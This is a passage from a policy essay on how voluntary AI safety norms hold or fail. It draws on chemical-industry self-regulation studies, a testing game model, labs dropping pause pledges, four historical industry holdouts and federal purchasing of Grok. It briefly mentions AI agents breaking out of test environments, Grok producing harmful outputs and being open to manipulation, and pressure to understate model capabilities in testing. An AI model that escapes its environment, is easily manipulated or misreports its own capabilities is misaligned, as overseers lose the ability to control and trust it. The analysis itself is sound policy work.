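Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry cut its emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, membership partly protected firms from scrutiny, and signing an AI pledge could likewise protect a lab that does little to keep it.

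The gap between members and non-members was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little statistical power. Their study is better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm.

It also has trouble with self-selection. If the firms with the hardest pollution problems were the ones that joined, members would look bad even if the program was working. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by finding pressures that would push a firm to join without directly changing pollution at the plant in question. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it would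 not directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounts to almost four years of lost progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a firm's plants. If it did spread, the true increase would be larger than the estimate.

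The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favorable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

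The smaller estimate is easier to believe. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give actual rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. The larger estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 without the program, almost four times the non-members' rate. That is possible if especially dangerous plants joined, but it relies on a very large statistical correction. The smaller estimate would still mean a reduction of almost 30%, which is a success for a program with no penalties.

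Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to how much each improvement benefited the firm. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and workers want to avoid getting hurt. Managers can also prevent many accidents by paying more attention. The program encouraged this by having chief executives sign annual safety reports and face their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution, however, takes expensive equipment, and firms often got little in return.

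The White House Accord also relies on internal reports and regular meetings, so it may help where a lab's own interests are at stake. Labs already want to prevent the theft of their model weights and avoid the embarrassment of their agents breaking out of test environments. The Accord will probably do less about risks that fall mainly on people outside the lab.

The Accord's outside auditors may not close this gap either. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions across 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents. One plausible explanation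 is that the auditors checked management practices, and a plant can follow all of those and still pollute.

### How defection spreads

In the chemical industry, careful firms shared the blame for careless firms' conduct. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry. A company then gets only part of the reward for its own good conduct, and its rivals' misconduct can take away the rest. The same problem can undo a safety norm among AI labs.

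Suppose each lab would earn $500 million from a new model if neither tested for dangerous abilities. Testing costs $40 million. A lab that skips it while its rival tests can release earlier, and takes $60 million of the rival's sales. If both labs test, each earns an extra $120 million, because customers trust AI more and legislators leave the industry alone. If either lab skips testing, neither gets the bonus.

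| The lab's earnings | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | $580 million | $400 million |
| Lab skips testing | $560 million | $500 million |

While its rival tests, a lab earns $20 million more by testing than by not testing. Once the rival stops, the lab earns $100 million less if it keeps testing than if it stops too. It may care about safety as much as before, but its shareholders are now paying for a benefit that no longer exists.

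The norm can even collapse before anyone breaks it. If *q* is the chance that the rival will test, testing pays only when

*q* × 120 > 40 + 60

so a lab has to be more than 83% sure of its rival. This gets harder as the number of labs grows. With five rivals, each independently 95% likely to test, the chance that all five do so is only 77%. If the bonus still depends on everyone and the other numbers stay the same, a lab would do better to skip testing even though every one of its rivals is probably going to comply.

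In this example, a penalty of more than $100 million for skipping tests could sustain the norm, because testing would then be more profitable whatever the rival did. The norm could also survive if customers could tell the labs apart. A careful lab that kept its $120 million bonus after its rival defected would earn $520 million by testing and $500 million by stopping. This is a strong argument for system cards and public comparisons, which help careful labs get credit for their own work.

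All the numbers are invented, and the bonus is the most doubtful. If it were less than $100 million, each lab would do better to skip testing even when its rival tested, and the norm would need penalties from the start. In 2023, part of the bonus came from the threat of regulation. That threat has since faded at the federal level, which makes a bonus below $100 million more realistic.

### Rules that depend on rivals

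Some companies now say openly that their safety rules depend on what their rivals do. A competitor-contingent clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI said that in this situation "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

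Anthropic went further and dropped a promise altogether. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but the third version, published in February 2026, left out that commitment. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher from the watchdog group the Midas Project, collects the reasons Anthropic's staff gave. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

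Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But a company that must slow down when it finds danger has a reason not to look very hard, so a strict pledge that only one company keeps may make that company's tests less reliable.

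Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from their pause pledges. In December 2025 METR was still quoting Meta's promise that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index called the changes at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, as Axios notes, but Anthropic's change is not in dispute.

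There is a reasonable case for making safeguards conditional on what rivals do. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone make a pathogen, a second company's refusals protect few people, because an attacker needs only one source. The careful company would lose customers, and perhaps its influence over the rest of the industry, for very little gain in safety.

This argument is much weaker for loss of control. Each poorly controlled model adds another chance for something to go wrong, whatever rivals have released, so OpenAI should find it hard to relax those safeguards and still meet its own condition about overall risk. The promise to stay more protective also sets no fixed minimum, because a lab that only has to be more careful than the least careful company can loosen its safeguards whenever that company does.

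Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. The broader objection is that OpenAI decides for itself when a rival's conduct justifies an exception. Gallagher argues that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies "can and will easily" discard such policies once they become inconvenient. But she thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to Kaplan's view.

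One holdout is not responsible for all of this. Kaplan spoke of competitors in general, and a lab is under most pressure from rivals whose models are about as good as its own, including rivals that mostly follow the norms. Companies that mostly follow the norms have also stretched their own rules without invoking any clause. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

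An open holdout gives every other company a real example to cite as an excuse when it wants to relax a rule. Companies will also find it much harder to keep promises that depend on others complying.

### Did criticism work on xAI?

xAI looks like a counterexample to the claim that strangers' safety has little effect on a company's reputation. In August 2025, weeks after public criticism, it published Grok 4's missing system card and its overdue safety framework. No customer had to suffer any harm first.

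The timing fits, but xAI had other reasons to publish. It had already released a draft of the framework, so it may have been planning to publish a final version anyway. It had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect at the start of August. California's legislature was considering SB 53, which would make publication compulsory. Criticism may well have sped up the August documents, but it is hard to argue that xAI published them only because of it.

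Publishing also required little sacrifice, so *G*, the gain from refusing in the test for whether a lever binds, was small, and even weak pressure could outweigh it. A lab gives up much more by holding back a finished model, and xAI did not let its new honesty limit delay Grok Code Fast 1. The public limit may still have had some effect. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% maximum. That could be luck, or xAI may have been paying attention to a number that outsiders could check.

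Critics can therefore reasonably expect public pressure to get a company to publish a document or a missing test result. To get it to delay a profitable model, they will usually need help from someone who can withdraw something the company needs.

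## Four firms that broke with their industry's standard

Other US industries have had holdouts, and people have already tried several of the levers that might work on an AI lab. A film distributor, a whiskey maker, an electric utility and a submersible company each broke with a standard that most of its peers followed. The film distributor and the whiskey maker largely got what they wanted. The utility lost its president and paid a record fine. The submersible company carried on until its vessel imploded with five people aboard.

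Much depended on gatekeepers, businesses such as cinema chains or broadcasters that control access to a market and can refuse firms that break a standard.

### A film without a seal

From 1934, Hollywood's trade association ran the Production Code Administration, an office that checked films against a moral code covering crime, sex, vulgarity, religion and other subjects. Distributors in the association submitted their scripts and finished films to the office and agreed to release nothing without its seal, according to the encyclopedia article *Censorship and Self-Regulation*. The code had begun as advice and no law required the seal, but outside pressure had made the code close to compulsory.

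The seal mattered because the five largest studios also owned cinemas. They had interests in only about 17% of the country's cinemas, but in at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. Harrison's Reports (1954), a trade paper, recalled that a film without a seal could not play in the important theaters, most of which belonged to companies that made and distributed films. It could play elsewhere, but it would lose most of its potential revenue.

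This made the studios gatekeepers against their competitors. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, an antitrust case unrelated to morals. Over the following years, court decrees forced the five studios to split from their cinemas. The new cinema companies had much less reason to turn away a film that would sell tickets.

United Artists took advantage of this in 1953 with *The Moon Is Blue*, Otto Preminger's romantic comedy based on a stage play by F. Hugh Herbert. The company could bear the risk better than most because it owned no cinemas and mainly distributed the work of independent producers. Joseph Breen, who ran the code office, refused the film a seal. At the time, the refusal was publicly attributed to words such as "virgin" and "seduce", but TCM's *The Moon Is Blue* reports that scholars later found the film's entire moral tone had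 drawn objections. United Artists released the film unchanged and without a seal, which no major Hollywood studio had done before.

Opponents then tried other levers. Boston banned the film, and the Catholic Legion of Decency condemned it. Jersey City's public safety commissioner charged the owners and manager of a cinema with obscenity, but a grand jury threw out the charge.

The controversy seems to have helped ticket sales. According to an advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953), the film took more than $8.5 million in 21 weeks at over 3,300 cinemas in the United States and Canada. Harrison's Reports gave a similar count of almost 3,500 cinemas. The advertisement also claimed that the film had earned 81% more than *High Noon* in the same 68 cities, but the film's promoters picked that comparison, so it deserves little weight. The antitrust case had raised *S*, the term for income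 recoverable elsewhere in the test for whether a lever binds, so much that losing the seal cost United Artists very little.

Breen's office had also made the code look arbitrary. Harrison's Reports thought the code had mostly served the industry well, but complained that the office had granted seals to *The Wild One* and at least a dozen other recent films that were just as offensive. The producer Samuel Goldwyn was asking for a revision too.

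The industry loosened the code in 1956, gave *The Moon Is Blue* a seal in 1961 and replaced the whole system with age ratings in 1968. The comedy helped bring this about, because after 1953 every distributor knew that a film could make money without a seal. Television was also taking away the audience, and in 1952 the Supreme Court had extended free-speech protection to films.

### Whiskey on Texas television

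American liquor makers banned their own radio advertising in 1936 and extended the ban to television in 1948. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the radio ban as a concession to people angered by the repeal of Prohibition. The liquor makers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, maintained the ban, which had no legal force. Beer and wine makers never adopted a similar ban.

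Seagram first tested the ban on cable in March 1996, during an equestrian event. In June it advertised Crown Royal whiskey on KRIS-TV, an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram said it did so because the ban penalized spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions (Los Angeles Times, *Other News*, 1996). Spirits sales had also been falling for about 15 years (The Christian Science Monitor, *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*).

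Seagram's complaint about fairness had some merit. Children who never saw a whiskey commercial still saw plenty for beer, so the ban deprived liquor makers of customers but only partly protected the public.

Critics turned to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. Mothers Against Drunk Driving asked it to study how all alcohol advertising affected children. The commission's chairman, Reed Hundt, called Seagram's commercials "a troubling new development", the Los Angeles Times reported in October. Representative Joseph Kennedy, who had already introduced a bill to ban liquor commercials on television, also asked for an FCC investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In November the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its own review, the newspaper reported in *FTC Launches Review of TV Liquor Ads*.

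The Distilled Spirits Council dropped the ban anyway on November 7, 1996, according to the Minnesota Daily, about five months after the Texas commercial. The council could have tried to punish Seagram, but releasing everyone was easier, since its other members would otherwise have stayed off television while Seagram advertised. The Supreme Court had also made a legal ban less likely that May, when it struck down Rhode Island's prohibition on advertising liquor prices.

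The regulatory threat then faded. Hundt needed three votes for an FCC inquiry in 1997, but one of the five seats was empty and he got only two, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC deadlocks on inquiry into liquor advertising on TV*. The other two members thought the matter belonged to the FTC, a commissioner said in a speech published by the FTC.

The large television networks kept refusing spirits commercials after the industry's own policy against them ended. The networks owned stations that needed federal licenses, and they sold a lot of beer advertising, which Mothers Against Drunk Driving also wanted the FCC to examine. A fight over spirits commercials could have put this much more valuable business at risk.

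NBC dropped its ban on spirits commercials in December 2001. It agreed to run them after 9 p.m., with actors aged at least 30, if the company had first paid for several months of messages about responsible drinking. Two members of Congress wrote that the decision smacked of profiteering. Legal experts quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press thought Congress would struggle to force the networks back to the old ban, and one doubted that it was a "front burner issue" for most Americans. NBC nevertheless reversed its decision in March 2002.

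A threat of legislation can therefore influence a gatekeeper even when the legislation is unlikely to pass, provided the gatekeeper has little to gain from the customer. Seagram, however, bought airtime from cable channels and local stations, so the networks could limit its audience but not restore the old norm.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, US utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO cannot close a plant; only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, watch a plant operate and then present their findings to the company's top managers at an exit meeting. In the 1980s INPO also gave each plant an overall rating, with 5 the lowest. INPO kept the results private.

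One outsider did see the evaluation reports: Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers. As a condition of insurance, NEIL required Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report on the company's reactors. NEIL could therefore learn of bad management before an accident. Its other members had a strong interest in catching problems early, because they would share the cost of a claim.

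Philadelphia Electric, an INPO member, failed to meet INPO's standards at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania but never rejected them. Zack Pate, INPO's president, recounts the history in a letter that the utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the NRC.

INPO found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984. A year later it rated the plant a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Managers reacted so defensively that INPO sent a special letter about their response. The rating improved to 4 in October 1986, but INPO still blamed many events at the plant on poor supervision.

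Those inspections missed the most serious problems. In late 1986 the company put six General Electric engineers on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who found some of them sleeping on duty, told the utility's managers without success, and then told the NRC. On March 31, 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. People interviewed afterward described rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

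The utility asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers, but it continued to blame the operators rather than its head office. INPO then bypassed the managers. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. He said its recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but the improvements were unlikely to last. INPO inspected again in September and put the plant back in the lowest category. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganized.

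Pate wrote to the head of the board committee on January 11, 1988. He called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and traced it to the low standards of corporate managers. Shift staff and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but nobody at the head office seemed to have faced any consequences. INPO also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, the leaders of the NRC and every member of the board. Together, the recipients could affect the utility's insurance, its partnerships, its permission to restart and its managers' jobs.

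On January 29, Austin accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management but insisted that Pate had raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The company brought in new leaders from the nuclear navy, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) worried that they were too close to the NRC's chairman, who had also served there. The NRC's fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988). Peach Bottom restarted in 1989.

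Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to chief executives' involvement and tough, private peer review, rather than to federal authority, penalties or public embarrassment. The industry certainly improved, with US reactors running about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the late 2000s.

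But Peach Bottom is a poor example of that theory. The chief executive attended INPO's meetings and heard its criticism for more than two years without fixing the plant. INPO's complaints threatened senior managers only after the NRC had closed the plant and Pate had taken the complaints to the board. The NRC made delay expensive, while INPO could tell the directors that a plan acceptable to the regulator would not fix the company.

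The insurance link's contribution is less clear. Pate made sure that NEIL would see his letter, but he didn't mention raising premiums or threaten the withdrawal of cover. The link's clearest effect was to show the bad ratings to an insurer with money at stake.

### The uncertified submersible

Classification societies are private organizations that check a vessel's design and construction against published rules. Most designers of deep-sea submersibles choose to have this outside check, according to Scientific American's *What Safety Features Should Subs like the Titan Be Equipped With?*. International guidelines for passenger submersibles were voluntary.

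US law was stricter and required a Coast Guard certificate for a submersible carrying even one paying passenger. But the Coast Guard certified such vessels only for dives to 150 feet, and OceanGate, a company in Washington state, wanted to take customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, at about 12,600 feet.

OceanGate had used a classification society for an earlier submersible, but not for the Titan. In a blog post, OceanGate (2019) argued that approving new designs often took several years and that educating outsiders about every innovation was "anathema to rapid innovation". It compared itself to SpaceX, which it said relied on inside experts.

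Part of this argument was reasonable, since nobody had written standards for a carbon fiber hull like the Titan's. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) also records complaints from industry leaders that the 150-foot limit discouraged new passenger operations, and recommends reviewing the rules. But the lack of standards for the hull was also a good reason to have outside experts examine it.

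OceanGate's alternative safeguard was a system of sensors that listened for damage and measured strain in the hull. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, told people it would give ample warning of danger. But one of the engineers involved told investigators that it was never designed to predict an imminent failure during a dive, and OceanGate never ended a dive because of its warnings. OceanGate's dissent was partly reasoned, since the company openly gave its reasons and offered a substitute, but the substitute did not cover the risk.

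People in the industry raised concerns at a 2017 meeting of the Marine Technology Society. In 2018 they drafted a letter warning Rush that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could lead to a catastrophe with "serious consequences for everyone in the industry". The U.S. Coast Guard counts more than 20 signatories, and Scientific American counts 38. The society's board decided that its rules did not allow it to send the letter, but Rush received a draft anyway. He told the chairman of the society's submersibles committee by phone that he was leaving the association, and the chairman replied that he could not leave because he had never paid to join.

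David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the Titan and reported 26 items that needed attention. OceanGate fired him five days later, on January 23, 2018. He filed a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles retaliation against whistleblowers, and OceanGate sued him for sharing confidential information. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation, though Lochridge later told GeekWire that the agency had been "handed everything". OSHA emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the intended officer never received the message. Lochridge withdrew his complaint that December, worn out by the legal fight.

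Boeing and a University of Washington laboratory also stopped working on OceanGate's project. In 2019 the director of engineering would not approve a trip to the *Titanic*, and the operator of the support ship withdrew because it feared that Canada might impound the ship. OceanGate told customers that it had cancelled the trip because of the ship, and hid the large crack that a pilot had found in the hull. It fired the director of engineering that July, then built a new hull and hired other ships.

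OceanGate also kept out of reach of regulators. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* describes a US owner, a Bahamian operating subsidiary and a Canadian support ship. The Bahamas would have registered the Titan only if a classification society had classed it, so OceanGate did not register it anywhere. The company called its paying passengers "mission specialists" and dived in international waters. An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush in 2017 that such trips would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush said he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

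The new hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before OceanGate took it to the *Titanic*, which lies at 3,840 meters. The hull carried customers there for three seasons. On June 18, 2023, it imploded at a depth of 3,346 meters, killing Rush and the four others on board.

The U.S. Coast Guard called the deaths preventable and mainly blamed OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice. It found that Rush had sidelined his board and that the company used firings to discourage people from raising concerns. It also considered OSHA's failure to investigate a missed opportunity, since early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply or abandon its plans. NTSB (2025), the report by the federal transport accident investigator, lists both insufficient voluntary guidance and insufficient US regulation among the safety issues.

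OceanGate's finances help explain why nothing worked. By 2023 the company was asking employees to go without pay, and Rush had advanced it $1.85 million in a year. Waiting years for certification could have finished the company, so *G*, its gain from refusing, was close to the value of the whole business. A financial penalty does little to deter a firm in that position, so someone probably needed the power to stop the dives.

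### What separated the outcomes

| | *The Moon Is Blue* | Seagram | Peach Bottom | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Seal of approval under a moral code | No spirits advertising on radio or television | INPO's standards for running a plant | Certification by a classification society |
| Who enforced it | Trade association, through the studios' cinemas until the decrees | Trade association and networks | INPO, with the NRC behind it | Nobody on the high seas |
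| Why the firm broke it | To sell a film it did not want to cut | Falling sales; beer and wine had no ban | Complacent, defensive management | Speed, cost and a new design |
| Levers tried | Refusal of the seal, local bans, obscenity charge | Appeals to regulators, a bill, networks' refusal | Peer ratings, shutdown, appeal to the board, notice to the insurer, fine | Industry letter, whistleblower complaint, partners' withdrawal |
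| Independent gatekeeper | Cinemas, which wanted the film | Networks, but not every station | None; the insurer belonged to the utilities | None |
| Regulator behind the norm | Local censors only | Divided | Strong | Easily avoided |
| Shared liability | Weak | Weak | Strong | Damage to reputation only |
| Profitable way around | Independent cinemas | Cable and local stations | None | International waters |
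| Outcome | Commercial success; the code weakened | Ban dropped in five months; networks held out | President resigned; plant reformed and restarted | Five deaths |

The three firms that had a profitable way around the standard continued to break with it. Philadelphia Electric had no such option because it needed the NRC's permission to run a reactor.

Independent gatekeepers were less dependable than they sound. Once the cinemas were free of the studios, they showed *The Moon Is Blue*. The networks refused Seagram for years, probably because refusing protected their other business. A gatekeeper with no commercial reason to enforce a standard may do business with the firm that rejects it.

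Shared liability gave the nuclear industry a strong reason to intervene, since an accident at one plant could hurt every utility. The submersible experts who wrote to Rush also feared that somebody else's accident could hurt them. But they had no inspectors, no common insurer and no regulator ready to act on what they knew, so they could only ask him to change his approach.

Four hand-picked cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover at most four of them. Peach Bottom had a strong regulator, strong shared liability and no way around the standard, so any of these could have made the difference. The cases are also famous partly because of how they ended. Firms that gave in after a private phone call left no comparable record, and someone writing in early 2023 might have listed the Titan as a successful defection.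 The four cases mainly show how particular levers can work or fail, and the studies of chemical plants are much better evidence of how a voluntary program performs on average.

The outcomes also differed in how bad they were for the public. Many people would now say United Artists was right to ignore the code. A standard can be widely accepted and still deserve to fail, so an AI lab's critics need to argue that the norm itself is good, as well as point out that others follow it.

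No federal agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so in that respect AI labs are more like OceanGate than Philadelphia Electric. Labs can also sell directly over the internet, and SpaceX owns its main data centers. Some of the companies that rent computing power to labs also build competing models. If they refused to serve a rival over safety, they would be more like the studios that owned the cinemas than like NBC, and might face similar antitrust complaints.

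Inspection is harder too, because a model that could escape human control is less obvious to an inspector than a sleeping reactor operator. There is also much less time. More than three years passed between INPO's warning in December 1984 and the resignation of the utility's president, whereas SpaceX released three new versions of Grok between July and September 2026.

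## Using government purchasing

Any federal agency can refuse to buy an AI model, even without the power to license one. Officials can write a voluntary norm into a contract without new legislation and ask bidders for unpublished test results.

Government purchasing is an unreliable lever because whoever runs the government decides how to use it. In 2025 and 2026, federal agencies adopted Grok despite repeated warnings about its safety. The Pentagon also tried to cut off Anthropic because the company would not drop two restrictions on the military's use of its model.

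### Writing a norm into a contract

A contracting officer, the official who awards and manages a contract, is rarely an expert on AI. Good contract terms therefore require things the officer can check, such as a document, a date or a test result. The wording below is an example.

| Step | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Set eligibility | "The developer of any model offered must have published a safety framework, including the conditions under which it will not release a model, and a system card for the model offered." |
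| Require evidence | "The bidder must supply the results of tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, name any outside evaluators, and certify that the results are accurate." |
| Test the product | "The agency may test the model before award and after each major update, in the configuration its staff will use." |
| Reserve suspension | "The agency may suspend use if evidence is late or false, or if safeguards materially weaken. It will give written reasons and restore use once the contractor has corrected the problem." |
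| Cover resellers | "A reseller must obtain these commitments from the model's developer, whether or not the developer handles government data." |

The eligibility rule needs to mention release conditions because a company can publish a framework that contains none. xAI would probably satisfy a rule that required only a framework and a system card. It might fail this one because it has not published its risk tiers. An agency could offer to read the tiers in confidence, which would answer the objection that publishing them helps attackers.

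Certification makes evidence more reliable, because a company that lies to a federal customer faces legal penalties that it would not face for breaking a pledge. Purchasers could also ask for copies of the reports that company boards receive under the White House Accord.

Most agencies could not run a serious test for bioweapons risk. It would make more sense for one federal body to test each model and share the results, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates models. Agencies could then focus on failures that matter in their own work, such as invented facts in a benefits decision.

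The right to suspend is of little use if the agency cannot work without the product. An office that has built its procedures around one model will find reasons to keep it, so the agency should arrange a second supplier before signing.

The reseller term blocks the easiest way to avoid the other terms. Agencies often get AI models through a cloud platform or inside another contractor's software, so the developer may never sign a contract with the government.

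### Ban, condition or preference

A ban excludes a named company or product until officials lift it. It is the most forceful option and the easiest to challenge in court, and it leaves the agency without a product its staff may like. A condition lets any company, including the holdout, win the contract by complying. A scoring preference lets noncompliant companies bid but gives them fewer points.

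Preferences are the easiest to introduce, but a low enough bid can outweigh them. Suppose an agency awards up to 10 points out of 100 for safety evidence and up to 30 for price. Each company's price score is 30 times the lowest bid divided by its own bid. The holdout gets 2 points for safety and its rival gets 9. If the holdout bids $0.42 and the rival bids $1, the holdout gets all 30 price points and the rival gets 12.6. The holdout's 17.4-point lead on price is more than twice its 7-point deficit on safety.

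Those prices are realistic, because AI companies have been selling their products to the federal government for almost nothing. A preference could work if the agency also set a minimum safety score, but that minimum would in effect be a condition of purchase.

A purchasing condition is usually the best choice, but federal competition law lets agencies restrict bidding only as far as their needs require. An agency can easily connect cyber or honesty tests to its needs, but a parks office would have more trouble explaining why it needs a chatbot whose maker has tested for bioweapons risk. A government-wide rule is easier to justify, because the government as a whole plainly has an interest in preventing a biological attack.

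### How Grok entered the government

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The award came days after xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, was more cautious at first. Wired reported in August that GSA had been preparing a deal with xAI and dropped it after the Hitler posts. Later that month, it reported on an internal email in which a GSA official, on White House instructions, told staff to make Grok available again as soon as possible.

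In September, GSA announced that each agency could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 until March 2027. xAI would provide engineers and training, and agencies could upgrade to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. The announcement did not mention any safety tests.

Critics tried to get the decision reversed through the administration's own rules. The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies wrote to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in August and October 2025. In February 2026 about 30 organizations signed another letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026). By then Grok had been producing sexualized images of women and children without their consent. The groups asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how agencies had approved it, and make xAI's safety tests and risk assessments public as a condition of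 any further federal use.

They relied on an executive order that requires federal AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and on OMB memos about managing risk. According to Public Citizen, the memos require agencies to stop using a system whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. This was sensible, because officials can ignore outsiders' standards more easily than their own. But the duty to stop applies to "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about people's rights or access to services. An agency that used Grok to summarize documents could argue that the duty did not apply.

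In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch, who works for Public Citizen, described suspension as routine risk management that does not presuppose wrongdoing. To the complaint that every model has flaws and Grok was being singled out, he replied that other models' risks do not excuse Grok's failure. That answer is convincing when the failure involves sexualized images of children. It is less convincing when the failure is a missing test or a vague framework, because an agency should hold every supplier to the same rule in those cases.

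Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* summarizes a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report on federal officials' own doubts about Grok. GSA officials had warned that it was overly compliant and open to manipulation, but a different agency, the Pentagon, later approved it for classified use.

In May 2026, however, Reuters reported that civilian agencies were hardly using Grok. An agency can accept a $0.42 offer and then not use the product, so a signed deal is poor evidence of how much the government depends on a model. The low use might reflect safety concerns, but it might equally mean that staff preferred other products or already had them.

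### What a federal refusal would cost SpaceX

If a hundred agencies signed up for the $0.42 deal, xAI would collect $42. Cancelling it would cost the company almost nothing directly, although xAI would lose some of the prestige of having the government as a customer and the chance to sell those agencies upgrades.

The Pentagon contract is larger but still a weak lever. The earlier illustration assumed that refusing a norm was worth $200 million a year to SpaceX. Even if the Pentagon would otherwise spend the contract's full $200 million in one year and was certain to cancel, SpaceX would lose no more than it gained by refusing. The real loss would probably be smaller, because $200 million is a ceiling.

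Federal agencies have much more influence over SpaceX as buyers of rocket launches. But an agency that cancelled a launch over Grok's safety record would mostly delay its own satellites. The cancellation would also be hard to defend in court, because it would penalize SpaceX's launch business for the faults of a different product.

A more realistic opportunity comes in March 2027, when the $0.42 deal expires. GSA could make renewal depend on the evidence that Public Citizen requested. Setting that condition would be easier than cancelling the agreement midway, and xAI could comply without admitting fault.

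### How the Pentagon used the lever on Anthropic

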